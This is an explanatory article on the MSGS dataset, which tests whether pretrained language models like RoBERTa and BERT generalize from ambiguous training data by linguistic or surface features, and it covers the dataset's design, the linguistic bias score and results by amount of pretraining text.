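# MSGS (Mixed Signals Generalization Set): a test of whether pretrained language models prefer linguistic or surface features

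## Representing a feature and preferring it

The Mixed Signals Generalization Set, or MSGS (pronounced "messages"), is an English dataset that tests which of two rules a language model learns when its training examples fit both. In one of its tasks, a model learns to sort sentences into two classes, 1 and 0. Every training sentence with label 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing", and in every one of them the word "the" also comes before the word "a". Sentences with label 0 have neither property. The model then has to classify new sentences that have one property without the other. Four invented sentences show the pattern:

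| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | "the" before "a" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girl who holds a cat is laughing. | yes | yes | 1 (training) |
| A girl who is holding the cat laughs. | no | no | 0 (training) |
| A girl who holds the cat is laughing. | yes | no | 1 by the verb rule, 0 by the word-order rule |
| The girl who is holding a cat laughs. | no | yes | 0 by the verb rule, 1 by the word-order rule |

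Either rule gives a perfect score in training, so only the model's answers on the last two sentences show which one it has learned. Unlike the word-order rule, the verb rule requires some knowledge of grammar, because all four sentences contain an "-ing" word and only the structure of the sentence shows whether that word belongs to the main verb.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues at New York University introduced the dataset in *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020). Each of its 20 tasks pairs a linguistic feature, which depends on grammar, with a surface feature, which anyone can read off the string of words or characters. The paper is about language processing and does not discuss AI alignment, where it also matters which rule a model has learned from its training.

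### Pretraining and inductive bias

The models learn in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a network learns to predict words in a large body of raw text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers. Some models, such as the GPT series, predict each word from the words before it. Masked language models instead predict hidden words in a sentence from the context on both sides. BERT is the best-known masked model. Yinhan Liu and colleagues published RoBERTa, a version of BERT with a revised training recipe and more training text, in 2019. Warstadt and colleagues estimate that RoBERTa's training text contains about 30 billion words.

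The second stage is fine-tuning. Researchers add a small classifier on top of the pretrained network and continue training on labelled examples of one task. An MSGS task has 10,000 training sentences, a tiny set compared with the pretraining data.

No finite set of examples determines a rule, since infinitely many rules fit it. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2020) illustrates this with two learners who see a blue triangle and hear it called a "blick". One concludes that "blick" means triangle, the other that it means blue thing. The example fits both rules, so the difference must come from the learners. A learner's inductive bias is its preference among rules that fit its training data equally well. Such a bias can exclude some rules, but often it only favours some over others. Recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, can in principle compute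 any function of the sentence, but they tend to learn functions that depend on neighbouring words.

A pretrained model's inductive bias towards grammar might come from the text it was pretrained on rather than from its design. The transformer, the design behind BERT and RoBERTa, builds in very little about language, and engineers also use it for images and protein sequences. But fine-tuning starts from the weights that pretraining produced, so the learner in the new task is the pretrained network. Two networks of identical design can therefore learn different rules from the same 10,000 sentences if one was pretrained on a million words and the other on a billion.

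### What probing leaves open

For a model to end up with the verb rule in the opening task, two things have to be in place. The model must represent the feature: it must encode the form of the main verb well enough that a classifier can learn to detect it when nothing competes with it. It must also prefer the feature, which means relying on it when another feature explains the training labels equally well. ("Prefer" describes a regularity in what the model does after training and implies no wish or deliberation.)

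Most of the early evidence that language models learn grammar concerned representation. In a probing study, researchers train a small classifier to predict a grammatical property from the vectors that a model computes for a sentence. Such probes have recovered parts of speech from BERT, and even much of the tree of dependencies between the words. A model must represent a feature to prefer it, but Warstadt's later lecture *Language Models and Human Language Acquisition* separates representation from use with the formula "Representing F ≠ Using F". Researchers train a probe on labels for exactly the property they have in mind, with no rival property that could also explain the labels. They might train one probe to recover the form of the main verb from RoBERTa and another to recover the order of "the" and "a", but success with both would not show which property the model would pick up in fine-tuning.

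This problem had already appeared in applied tasks. SQuAD contains more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and a system has to pick out the words in the paragraph that answer each question. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added to each paragraph a sentence that shared many words with the question but didn't answer it. One paragraph names John Elway as the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at 38. After they added a sentence about a quarterback Jeff Dean and "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a system that had correctly answered John Elway switched to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen published systems, the average F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. Human readers lost about 13 points on the same test, which took the worst result over several added sentences, and only about 3 when a single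 added sentence was chosen at random. The systems were evidently matching words. But they predate BERT, and one cannot tell from a low score alone whether a system lacked the relevant grammar or had it and didn't use it.

Better evidence for the gap came from textual inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A system can get this right by parsing the passive, or by treating a sentence as implying any other sentence built from its words. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, distinguished these two methods with pairs such as "The actor was paid by the judge" and "The actor paid the judge", where the second sentence uses only words from the first but is not implied by it. They tested four systems trained on MNLI, a standard collection of about 393,000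 sentence pairs. On pairs where shortcuts of this type give the wrong answer, most scores were below 10%, while guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

What makes the zero striking is that Yoav Goldberg had found the same version of BERT to be good at matching verbs with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues concluded that BERT most likely had the information, and that MNLI had not made clear how it bears on inference. This is an inference from two separate tests, but it fits what happened when they added 30,000 examples of the troublesome kinds to the training data: BERT then did very well. (Some of that gain may be familiarity with the sentence templates, since BERT still failed on some types of sentence that they had held back.)

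Natural datasets don't show how much of the failure comes from the data and how much from the learner. In MNLI, 2,158 examples support the word-overlap shortcut and 261 contradict it, and about half of the 261 contain a negation that a system could treat as a separate cue. The data therefore lean towards the shortcut. To isolate the learner's share, an experimenter has to make the training data exactly ambiguous between the two rules.

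### The poverty of the stimulus design

Linguists had a method for this, which Wilson (2006) named the poverty of the stimulus method in *Learning Phonology With Substantive Bias*. Wilson taught participants a language game in which a "k" sound becomes "ch", roughly as if "keep" turned into "cheap". He gave them examples of the change before only some vowels, then tested them on others. People who had learned the change before the vowel of "cape" extended it to the vowel of "keep", but people who had learned it before the vowel of "keep" did not extend it to that of "cape". The training gave neither group any evidence about the new vowel, so the asymmetry had to come from the learners. The asymmetry matches a pattern across languages, and Wilson traced it to how similar "k" and "ch" sound before each vowel.

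The general experimental design is to train on cases where two rules agree, then test on cases where they disagree. Its name comes from Noam Chomsky's argument about how children learn grammar, which is usually illustrated with English questions. "My walrus can giggle" becomes "Can my walrus giggle?" A child who hears such pairs could conclude that the main verb's auxiliary moves to the front, or that the first auxiliary in the sentence does. The two rules give different results only for sentences like "My walrus that will eat can giggle". Moving the main verb's auxiliary gives "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?", and moving the first one gives "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?" Children reliably learn the main-verb rule, which depends on the sentence's structure. Chomsky held that they hardly ever hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, and concluded that the preference for structure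 is innate.

Linguists still dispute this. Some have found decisive sentences in ordinary speech, others reply that these are too rare to matter, and a third group argues that the rest of the language gives indirect evidence for structure. It is also unclear what language models can contribute. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, point out that even models trained on child-sized corpora often go through the same text several times, and that masked models cannot generate sentences, which any model of human language should be able to do. The experimental design measures the bias of whatever learner is tested, so it does not depend on the outcome of this debate.

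*Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus* (McCoy, Frank and Linzen, 2018) tested recurrent networks on the question task. The networks learned to turn statements into questions, but the training set contained no questions formed from statements like the one about the walrus that will eat. It did include such statements with the instruction to repeat them unchanged, so the sentence type was not new to the networks. Only one of six network designs showed a strong preference for moving the main verb's auxiliary. The random starting weights also mattered a good deal. Most networks of another design moved the first auxiliary, but one that differed only in its starting weights chose the correct auxiliary nearly every time.

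In the same study, McCoy and colleagues showed that networks can represent a feature yet learn a rule that does not use it. They trained simple classifiers to identify the main verb's auxiliary from the networks' internal encodings. The classifiers worked well for most network designs, including some whose networks nearly always moved the first auxiliary instead of the main verb's.

In their 2020 study, McCoy and colleagues tested whether networks that chose the structural rule for questions would also choose it when changing past-tense sentences into the present. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", the verb should agree with "zebra", but a rule based on the nearest noun makes it agree with "yaks". All the networks that read sentences word by word used the nearest noun, even those that had chosen the structural rule for questions, so success on a single task is weak evidence of a general bias.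 The only network to choose the structural rule on both tasks was one whose computations followed the correct grammatical tree of each sentence. It got 99% of the decisive words right on one task and 94% on the other. Both kinds of network could learn either rule from unambiguous data, so they differed in which rule they preferred, not in which they could learn.

None of these networks had been pretrained on natural text. Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, applied the design to BERT, which had been pretrained on such text. They fine-tuned it on four ambiguous tasks, with 20 runs each, and measured how often it classified both sentences of a test pair correctly; random guessing would score 25%. On the question task, every run exceeded 99%. The median was over 92% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself", and over 99% for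 a task about the tense of an embedded verb. It was close to zero for the fourth task, about words like "any" that need a negation.

The tense task is the most informative of the four. BERT's pretraining text contains real questions, including some that show the rule is structural, so BERT may have applied a rule it already had on the question task. No text would have taught it the arbitrary task of sorting sentences by the tense of an embedded verb, yet it relied on structure there too.

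Warstadt and Bowman acknowledged that a surface rule nobody had thought of might happen to agree with the structural one on the test sentences. They estimated the probability of this happening in at least three of four tasks at about 5%, but that figure assumes a surface rule is equally likely to classify a pair in any of the four possible ways, and the real odds are unknown. They also had no version of BERT without pretraining to compare against, and used the 2018 results for recurrent networks instead.

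### What MSGS added

MSGS keeps the design and addresses several of these gaps. It pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, so its conclusions no longer depend on one or two constructions. Each of the nine features also has a control task, in which that feature alone determines the label. Warstadt and colleagues set aside results for models that fail the relevant control, because a model that ignores a feature it cannot detect has not shown a preference. As in any experiment of this type, a model could still be using an unsuspected third rule.

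MSGS also varies the amount of counter-evidence. In some runs, all the training data are ambiguous. In others, the two rules disagree on 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences, and the labels for those sentences follow the linguistic rule. Two models may both follow the surface rule when the data are fully ambiguous, but one may switch to the linguistic rule with 10 such sentences in 10,000 while the other needs 100. Varying the counter-evidence therefore shows how strong a bias is, while the basic design shows only its direction. The mixed training sets are also closer to ordinary training data, which usually contain a little evidence against the shortcut, as MNLI does with its 261 counterexamples.

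The largest addition was a range of models. Warstadt and colleagues pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and tested them alongside the published model, which was pretrained on 30 billion. Warstadt and Bowman could test only whether one finished model had a structural bias. Testing a series of models on identical tasks can show how much training text is needed before a feature becomes detectable, and how much is needed before the model starts to rely on it.

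## How the dataset is built and scored

Warstadt and colleagues built the tasks from nine yes-or-no features of a sentence, four linguistic and five surface. The examples below are theirs, and most sentences in the dataset are longer.

| Type | Feature | Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Morphology | Does it have an irregular past-tense verb? | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
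| Linguistic | Syntactic category | Does it have an adjective? | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
| Linguistic | Syntactic construction | Is it a control construction? | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
| Linguistic | Syntactic position | Does the main verb end in "-ing"? | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |
| Surface | Absolute position | Is "the" the first word? | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased a mouse. |
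| Surface | Length | Is it longer than a set number of words (here three)? | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |
| Surface | Lexical content | Does it contain "the"? | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | Relative position | Does "the" come before "a"? | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
| Surface | Orthography | Is it in title case? | The Cat Chased a Mouse. | The cat chased a mouse. |

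The task about the laughing girl pairs syntactic position with relative position. Surface features depend only on the identity or position of a word, the number of words, or capitalization, while linguistic features depend on tense, parts of speech or sentence structure. Some surface features are still not trivial for RoBERTa, which receives text as fragments of words.

Syntactic construction, the least familiar of the nine features, concerns the difference between control and raising. In both "Sue is eager to sleep" and "Sue is likely to sleep", Sue is the one who would sleep. In the first sentence, she is also the one who is eager. Linguists call this control (unrelated to control tasks), because the subject of "eager" determines who does the sleeping. In the second sentence, "likely" describes the whole event of Sue sleeping, and "Sue" is its subject only in form. Linguists call this raising,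 because in some theories the name has moved up from the lower clause. The word "there", which refers to nothing, can be the subject of "likely" but not of "eager": "There is likely to be a party" is good English, but "There is eager to be a party" is not. MSGS includes both adjectives and verbs, which show the same contrast ("Fred asked you to leave" is control, "Fred expects you to leave" is raising).

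The 20 ambiguous tasks have 50,000 sentences each, and the nine control tasks have 30,000 each. A program generates the sentences by filling templates with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries. Every word stem in the vocabulary also occurs in the text Warstadt and colleagues used to pretrain their models, so a model's failure cannot be due to unknown words.

### A set of eight sentences

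For the ambiguous tasks, the program generates sentences in sets of eight. Within a set, three things vary independently: the linguistic feature, the surface feature, and the domain, meaning the group of templates from which the sentence comes. This set belongs to the task that pairs syntactic position with lexical content:

| Use | Domain | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
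| Training | in | yes | yes | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. |
| Training | in | no | no | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. |
| Inoculation | in | yes | no | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed some vase. |
| Inoculation | in | no | yes | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying the vase. |
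| Test | out | yes | no | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. |
| Test | out | no | yes | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. |
| Auxiliary | out | yes | yes | These reports that all students built the school were impressing some children. |
| Auxiliary | out | no | no | These reports that all students were building that school had impressed some children. |

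As in the opening task, each of the eight sentences contains exactly one "-ing" verb.

The training pair is ambiguous because the linguistic and surface features agree, and such pairs make up 99% to 100% of the training data. The inoculation pair uses the same templates, but the two features disagree. Some runs include a small share of these pairs as counter-evidence. The test pair also separates the two features, but in new templates, and the model is scored on sentences like these. The auxiliary pair uses the new templates too, but the features agree, so these sentences test whether the model can handle the new templates, whichever rule it has learned.

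Control tasks have only one feature, so their sentences come in sets of four, with and without the feature in each domain.

### New templates and new words

The test is only informative if a model cannot do well on it by memorizing the training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how much a small classifier can memorize. They assigned each word in a vocabulary a random part of speech, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a network with one hidden layer to predict these labels from a language model's vectors. The network got 92.8% right, compared with 97.3% for real parts of speech. (Hewitt and Liang also call their random-label tasks "control tasks", but in MSGS the labels of a control task follow a real feature.) This kind of memorization works only for words in the classifier's training data, and on new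 words the classifier can do no better than chance.

When a feature depends on knowing particular words, MSGS uses different words in the training and test sentences. This applies to the irregular verbs, the adjectives, and the control and raising words. Memorizing that "slept" goes with label 1 won't help a model classify an irregular verb that appears only in the test. The exception is syntactic position, where the same "-ing" verbs appear in both training and test.

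Training and test sentences come from separate templates, so a model cannot succeed by recognizing a familiar sentence frame. The competing verb comes after the main verb in the training sentences above ("destroyed") but before it in the test sentences ("built"), where it is inside a clause attached to "reports". A model that had learned to check whether the first verb ends in "-ing" would classify the two training sentences correctly and both test sentences wrongly, as would a model that relied on "the". The "-ing" rule would probably fail during training, because the templates vary the order of the clauses, but it illustrates why a negative score does not prove that a model used the intended surface feature.

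Other details block specific shortcuts. The morphology task contrasts irregular past verbs only with plural present verbs such as "meow", because an "-s" ending or an auxiliary such as "have" would reveal the class. In the category task, the test sentences include nouns like "president", because otherwise a single lowercase word after "was" would always be an adjective. For relative position, sentences generally have four slots for words like "the" and "a", which allows six ways of placing one "the" before one "a". MSGS divides these six between the domains.

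### The linguistic bias score

The linguistic bias score (LBS) is the Matthews correlation between a model's answers and the linguistic labels of the test sentences. Its formula uses four counts. Among sentences with linguistic label 1, TP is the number the model puts in class 1 and FN is the number it puts in class 0. Among sentences with linguistic label 0, TN is the number it puts in class 0 and FP is the number it puts in class 1.

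LBS = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP) × (TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TN + FN))

Suppose a test has 500 sentences with label 1 and 500 with label 0, and a model classifies 450 of the first group and 400 of the second correctly. Then TP = 450, FN = 50, TN = 400 and FP = 100. The numerator is 180,000 − 5,000 = 175,000. The denominator is the square root of 550 × 500 × 500 × 450, or about 248,700, so the LBS is about 0.70.

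If the same model reversed every answer, the counts would become TP = 50, FN = 450, TN = 100 and FP = 400. The numerator would change sign and the denominator would stay the same, so the LBS would be about −0.70. This symmetry suits the test data because the surface label is always the opposite of the linguistic one. A model scores 1 if it always follows the linguistic rule and −1 if it always follows the surface rule.

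The model in the example gets 85% of the answers right. When the two classes are equally large and the model makes equally many errors in each, the LBS is twice the accuracy minus one, so 85% corresponds to 0.70 and 50% to 0. The scale of the Matthews correlation makes the direction of a bias easy to read. Statisticians often recommend this measure for data in which one class is much larger than the other, but the classes in MSGS are balanced, so that advantage doesn't apply here.

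### What a score of zero can mean

Warstadt and colleagues interpret an LBS of 0 as showing neither bias. Several quite different kinds of behaviour can produce this score under the formula, though the paper does not go through them.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which the linguistic feature is an adjective and the surface feature is the word "the". In training, "The big dog barked" has label 1 and "A dog barked" has label 0. The test sentences are "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked". A model could fit the training data perfectly by answering 1 only when a sentence has both features, and it would then answer 0 to both test sentences. It could fit the data just as well by answering 1 when a sentence has either feature, and it would then answer 1 to both.

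For a model that gives one constant answer, the formula yields zero divided by zero. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, resolve this by replacing the empty counts with a tiny number and letting it shrink, in which case the coefficient approaches 0. By this convention, a model with a definite rule about both features gets the same score as one that tosses a coin. The table compares these cases with some others:

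| What the model has learned | Answers on test sentences | LBS | Answers on auxiliary sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The linguistic rule | match the linguistic labels | 1 | all correct |
| The surface rule | match the surface labels | −1 | all correct |
| Answer 1 only if both features occur | always 0 | 0 by convention | all correct |
| Answer 1 if either feature occurs | always 1 | 0 by convention | all correct |
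| The linguistic rule for half of the test templates, the surface rule for the rest | half match each set of labels | 0 | all correct |
| The training sentences by heart, with guesses on new ones | random | about 0 | about half correct |

Even a simple classifier could learn either of the two combined rules. In a simplified example, a classifier adds 0.6 points if a sentence has the linguistic feature and 0.5 if it has the surface feature, and answers 1 if the total exceeds some threshold. Every training sentence totals either 1.1 or 0, so any threshold between these values fits the labels perfectly. The test sentences total 0.6 or 0.5. With a threshold of 0.55 the classifier scores 1, but with a threshold of 0.3 or 0.8 it gives every test sentence the same answer and scores 0. The weights are the same in all three cases, so a model can score 0 without weighting the two features equally,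 and can score 1 while weighting them almost equally.

The auxiliary sentences identify the model that guesses, because it also does badly on them. They cannot distinguish the other rows, because both features always agree in these sentences. The individual test answers can distinguish those rows by showing whether a model always answered 0, always answered 1, or switched rules between templates. Control tasks help less. A model that passes both relevant controls can detect each feature when trained on that feature alone, but a control run fine-tunes a separate copy of the model, so it does not show how the copy trained on ambiguous data combined the two features.

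### Control tasks and inoculation

Warstadt and colleagues count a control task as failed if the Matthews correlation on it is below 0.7. They apply this threshold to each combination of a pretrained model and a learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. If a combination fails the adjective control, they exclude its results on all five tasks that involve adjectives.

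In a balanced test, the 0.7 threshold corresponds to about 85% correct answers. It excludes models that detect either feature too poorly to use it, but a model can still pass with 85% on the linguistic feature and 100% on the competing surface feature. If that model then follows the surface rule, part of the reason may be that it detects the surface feature more reliably.

The method of adding a little counter-evidence, called inoculation, comes from *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Schwartz and Smith, 2019), which studied test sets designed to make models fail. Liu, Schwartz and Smith fine-tuned each model on a small number of the difficult examples and checked whether it still failed. This removed the difficulty of some test sets but not others. When a few examples are enough to fix a failure, the cause is probably a gap in the training data rather than an inability of the model.

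Even with the largest share of inoculation data in MSGS, 1% of the training data, the surface rule still gives the right label for 99% of the training sentences, so training does little to discourage a model from using it. Only the linguistic rule fits all the training sentences. The two combined rules fail because the inoculation data include sentences with only the linguistic feature, labelled 1, and sentences with only the surface feature, labelled 0.

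All of this counter-evidence favours the linguistic rule. MSGS has no runs in which a few sentences are labelled by the surface rule instead, so it cannot measure how easily a model's preference for a linguistic rule can be reversed. It cannot distinguish two models that score 1 on fully ambiguous data, even if ten contrary examples would change the behaviour of one.

### What the nine features leave out

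Each feature represents a broad category but tests only a narrow part of it. For example, MSGS tests morphology, the whole system of word forms, only with irregular past-tense verbs. Because the sentences in the other class have present-tense verbs, a model can solve the task by distinguishing past from present, without knowing which verbs are irregular. Warstadt and colleagues warn against strong conclusions about which linguistic features RoBERTa favours, since the dataset covers so few of them. MSGS also covers only English.

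The templates also limit variety, with six sentence types for syntactic position across both domains and 19 templates for adjectives. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) criticize this way of making test sentences in BLiMP, a benchmark of acceptable and unacceptable sentence pairs whose generation software MSGS reuses. In BLiMP's tests of subject-verb agreement, the subject is always the first noun, so a model could succeed without grasping sentence structure. They also trained simple models based on sequences of five words or five parts of speech. On about a third of BLiMP's 67 test sets, at least one of these did better than a small transformer trained on the same child-directed speech. MSGS is less vulnerable because its test templates differ from its training templates, though a rule based on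 word order could still happen to work in both.

Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also object to implausible sentences, because the oddity might interact with the grammar under test. MSGS contains many, such as "The lawyer was sinking all canoes". Warstadt and colleagues reply that plausibility is independent of all nine features, so it should not affect a model that encodes them. This is reasonable because odd sentences occur in both classes, but they did not test the claim with more natural sentences.

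The researchers tried several linguistic features besides the four in MSGS, but dropped them when early experiments showed that their models did not encode them. One was whether a sentence contains a pair of antonyms, as in "The little girl likes the big dog". The task used 21 pairs of adjectives and 21 pairs of verbs, divided between the domains, and only the published RoBERTa-base model could learn even the control task. It made sense to drop the feature, but models with less pretraining could often detect the four that remain. Results on these four would therefore make linguistic features in general look easier to detect than they are.

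## How much pretraining a linguistic preference takes

To trace how a preference develops, Warstadt and colleagues needed models that differed mainly in how much text they were pretrained on. They drew four samples of 1 million to 1 billion words from Wikipedia and from books on the self-publishing site Smashwords, mixing the two sources in roughly constant proportions. They pretrained 25 versions of RoBERTa with randomly chosen settings on each of the three smaller samples, and 10 on the largest. From each group they kept three models of equal size, choosing those that predicted hidden words best. The published RoBERTa-base brought the total to 13 models.

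They fine-tuned each model on the nine control tasks and on four versions of each of the 20 ambiguous tasks, with 0, 10, 30 and 100 inoculation sentences among the 10,000 training sentences. They ran each of these at three learning rates, which makes 267 runs per model and 3,471 in all.

### Detecting a feature and relying on it

Most models scored close to 1 on most of the control tasks. The exceptions were the tasks on adjectives and the control construction, where the models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly.

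The ambiguous tasks gave a very different picture:

| Pretraining text | Rule followed without inoculation | Inoculation share at which the linguistic rule takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | surface | the switch is never complete, even at 1% |
| 10 million words | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | surface | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | surface | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
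| About 30 billion words (RoBERTa-base) | mixed, leaning linguistic | partway through the switch at 0% |

The models pretrained on 100 million words could detect all four linguistic features, but when the training data fit both a linguistic and a surface rule, they mostly followed the surface rule, as did the models pretrained on 1 billion words. Models could detect irregular verbs and the form of the main verb after only 1 million words, yet even 1 billion did not produce an overall preference for linguistic rules. Warstadt and colleagues concluded that most of the pretraining behind a linguistic bias goes into learning which features matter rather than learning the features themselves.

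The rows of the table are not perfectly comparable. Since the researchers dropped results for models that failed a control, the scores of the two smallest groups depend more on the two features that those models could detect. The inoculation levels are also widely spaced. The 10-million-word and 100-million-word models both switch somewhere between 30 and 100 contrary sentences, so the numbers they need could be far apart or the same.

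### The competing feature matters

"Surface bias" is an average over five surface features that behave quite differently. Most of the models hardly used sentence length, and usually followed the linguistic feature when the two competed, even without inoculation. But the models nearly always followed title case over a linguistic feature. They also tended to follow the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a" over the linguistic features, but less strongly.

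On tasks where the surface feature was the presence of "the", RoBERTa-base usually classified new sentences by a linguistic feature, such as the form of the main verb, even though "the" had predicted every training label. None of the other twelve models did so without inoculation.

The task that pairs irregular verbs with title case shows the effect of inoculation most clearly. RoBERTa-base adopted the verb rule when 10 in 10,000 sentences contradicted the title-case rule. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 such sentences to do so reliably. The 1-million-word models eventually stopped following title case but never adopted the verb rule.

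Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) later found the same contrast between length and title case in *More Room for Language*. They mainly studied models that can look up related text during pretraining, and one of their tests was the full set of 20 MSGS tasks. They ran it on BERT and on models they had pretrained on about 400 million words of Wikipedia. When length was the competing feature, the average linguistic bias score was 0.66 for BERT and 0.68 for their standard model, which had no lookup. With title case, the scores were −0.95 and −1.00. The two models differed most when the competing feature was the presence of "the", where BERT scored 0.28 and the standard model scored −0.63.

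BERT averaged −0.10 over all 20 tasks, but would have averaged about 0.11 without the four title-case tasks. Whether BERT has a linguistic or a surface bias overall therefore depends on which surface features MSGS includes.

### Is it the amount of text?

The best evidence that more text strengthens the linguistic preference comes from comparing the 100-million-word models with the 1-billion-word models. They have the same design, number of parameters (125 million) and kinds of text. Two of the three models in each group also share their batch size and maximum number of training steps, although early stopping may have ended some runs sooner. The models with more text needed less inoculation, but this shows only that their surface bias was weaker. Without inoculation, both groups still preferred surface features, so RoBERTa-base is the only evidence that pretraining can reverse the bias.

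RoBERTa-base differs from the other models in more than the amount of text:

- It is a single pretrained model, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether a second one with different starting weights would behave in the same way. McCoy and colleagues had found that starting weights alone could change which rule a network learned.
- Its pretraining text includes news, web pages and stories from the web as well as Wikipedia and books. News and web pages contain many headlines, for instance, which might affect what a model learns about title case.
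- It trained for much longer. Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023), in *Mini Minds*, give a figure of more than 40 passes over its text, which would come to over a trillion words. The longest training run among the 1-billion-word models covered at most about 65 billion word fragments.

The results for the 1-million-word models are also confounded, because these models are smaller than the rest. They have only 45 million parameters and half as many layers, which the researchers chose to avoid overfitting. They were also very poor language models, with a perplexity between 134 and 153, compared with about 11 for the 10-million-word models. Perplexity measures uncertainty about a hidden word, and a value of 134 is roughly like choosing among 134 equally likely options. The 1-million-word models' failure to complete the switch may come from the small network as well as from the small amount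 of text.

BERT is a rough intermediate point. Its pretraining text was about 3.3 billion words of Wikipedia and books, the kind of text that Warstadt and colleagues tried to recreate. Its average score in the tests by Samuel and colleagues was near zero, roughly what one would expect if the bias reverses somewhere between 1 billion and 30 billion words. But BERT is again one model with its own design and training recipe.

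Warstadt and colleagues noted that the first pretrained models to do well on language-understanding tasks, such as BERT, had been trained on about this much text. This suggested to them a "crucial data threshold" below which pretraining would help little in most applications, at least with the model designs of the time. They thought the threshold might also explain why years passed between the first neural language models and the first major uses of pretraining.

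Later results count against the threshold. The standard 400-million-word model from Samuel and colleagues averaged 82.2 on GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with BERT's 82.1. Its F1 score on SQuAD, the question-answering dataset, was 91.2, compared with BERT's 88.4. Yet its average LBS over the 20 MSGS tasks was −0.47. This model has a newer design meant for small corpora, so it does not contradict the claim about 2020 designs, but it shows that a model can be useful after fine-tuning and still have a strong surface bias on MSGS. It also shows that any threshold for usefulness depends on more than the number of words.

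### What the BabyLM scores average

In 2023, Warstadt and a different team of colleagues ran the first BabyLM Challenge. Participants pretrained models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. The larger limit is more than a child typically hears by the age of 13. MSGS was one of the tests that the organizers withheld until two weeks before the deadline for results, so that nobody could tailor a model to them. For comparison, the organizers also tested RoBERTa-base and Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, pretrained on about 2 trillion word fragments.

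The challenge used 11 MSGS tasks. Six were ambiguous, pairing three linguistic features (main verb, adjectives and the control construction) with two surface features (the presence of "the", and "the" before "a"). The other five were the matching control tasks. The organizers removed every example containing a word that did not occur at least twice in the 10-million-word corpus, and warned against comparing the results with earlier ones on the full dataset.

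Two entries did especially well on MSGS. ELC-BERT (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023, *Not all layers are equally as important*) changes the transformer so that each layer receives a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers. Contextualizer (Chenghao Xiao, Thomas Hudson and Noura Al Moubayed) combines pieces of text from different contexts into new training samples.

| Model | Pretraining text | Overall MSGS score | Mean of the six ambiguous tasks | Lowest and highest ambiguous score |
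|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | about 2 trillion word fragments | 0.26 | −0.24 | −0.96 and 0.93 |
| RoBERTa-base | about 30 billion words | 0.24 | −0.37 | −0.95 and 0.46 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 0.47 | 0.10 | −0.53 and 0.97 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million words | 0.58 | 0.24 | −0.35 and 0.88 |

The overall scores are easy to misread because they average all 11 tasks, including the controls. A model with perfect control scores and no preference on the ambiguous tasks would get 5/11, or about 0.45. ELC-BERT's 0.47 is therefore barely above neutral, and Llama 2 and RoBERTa-base have a surface bias despite their positive overall scores. Of the 13 models whose ambiguous scores the organizers report separately, only ELC-BERT and Contextualizer averaged above zero on those tasks.

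Llama 2 was pretrained on more than 60 times as much text as RoBERTa-base, yet its average score was only a little higher and still negative. It scored 0.93 when the control construction competed with the presence of "the", but −0.96 when the main verb competed with word order. Its average may be low partly because Llama 2, unlike RoBERTa, is not a masked language model. Comparing only one model of each type can't separate the effects of the amount of text, model size and training method.

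The RoBERTa-base results also partly conflict with the 2020 findings. On the task that pairs the main verb with the presence of "the", the model scored −0.95, almost perfect adherence to the surface rule, although in 2020 it had usually preferred linguistic features to "the". On the other two tasks involving "the", it leaned towards the linguistic rule, scoring 0.46 and 0.36. The filtered data, different fine-tuning settings or chance could explain the discrepancy.

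### Many passes over little text

ELC-BERT's high score raised the possibility that repetition could make up for a shortage of text. The model went through its 100 million words more than 450 times, so it processed about as many training samples as BERT did, using about 3% as much text.

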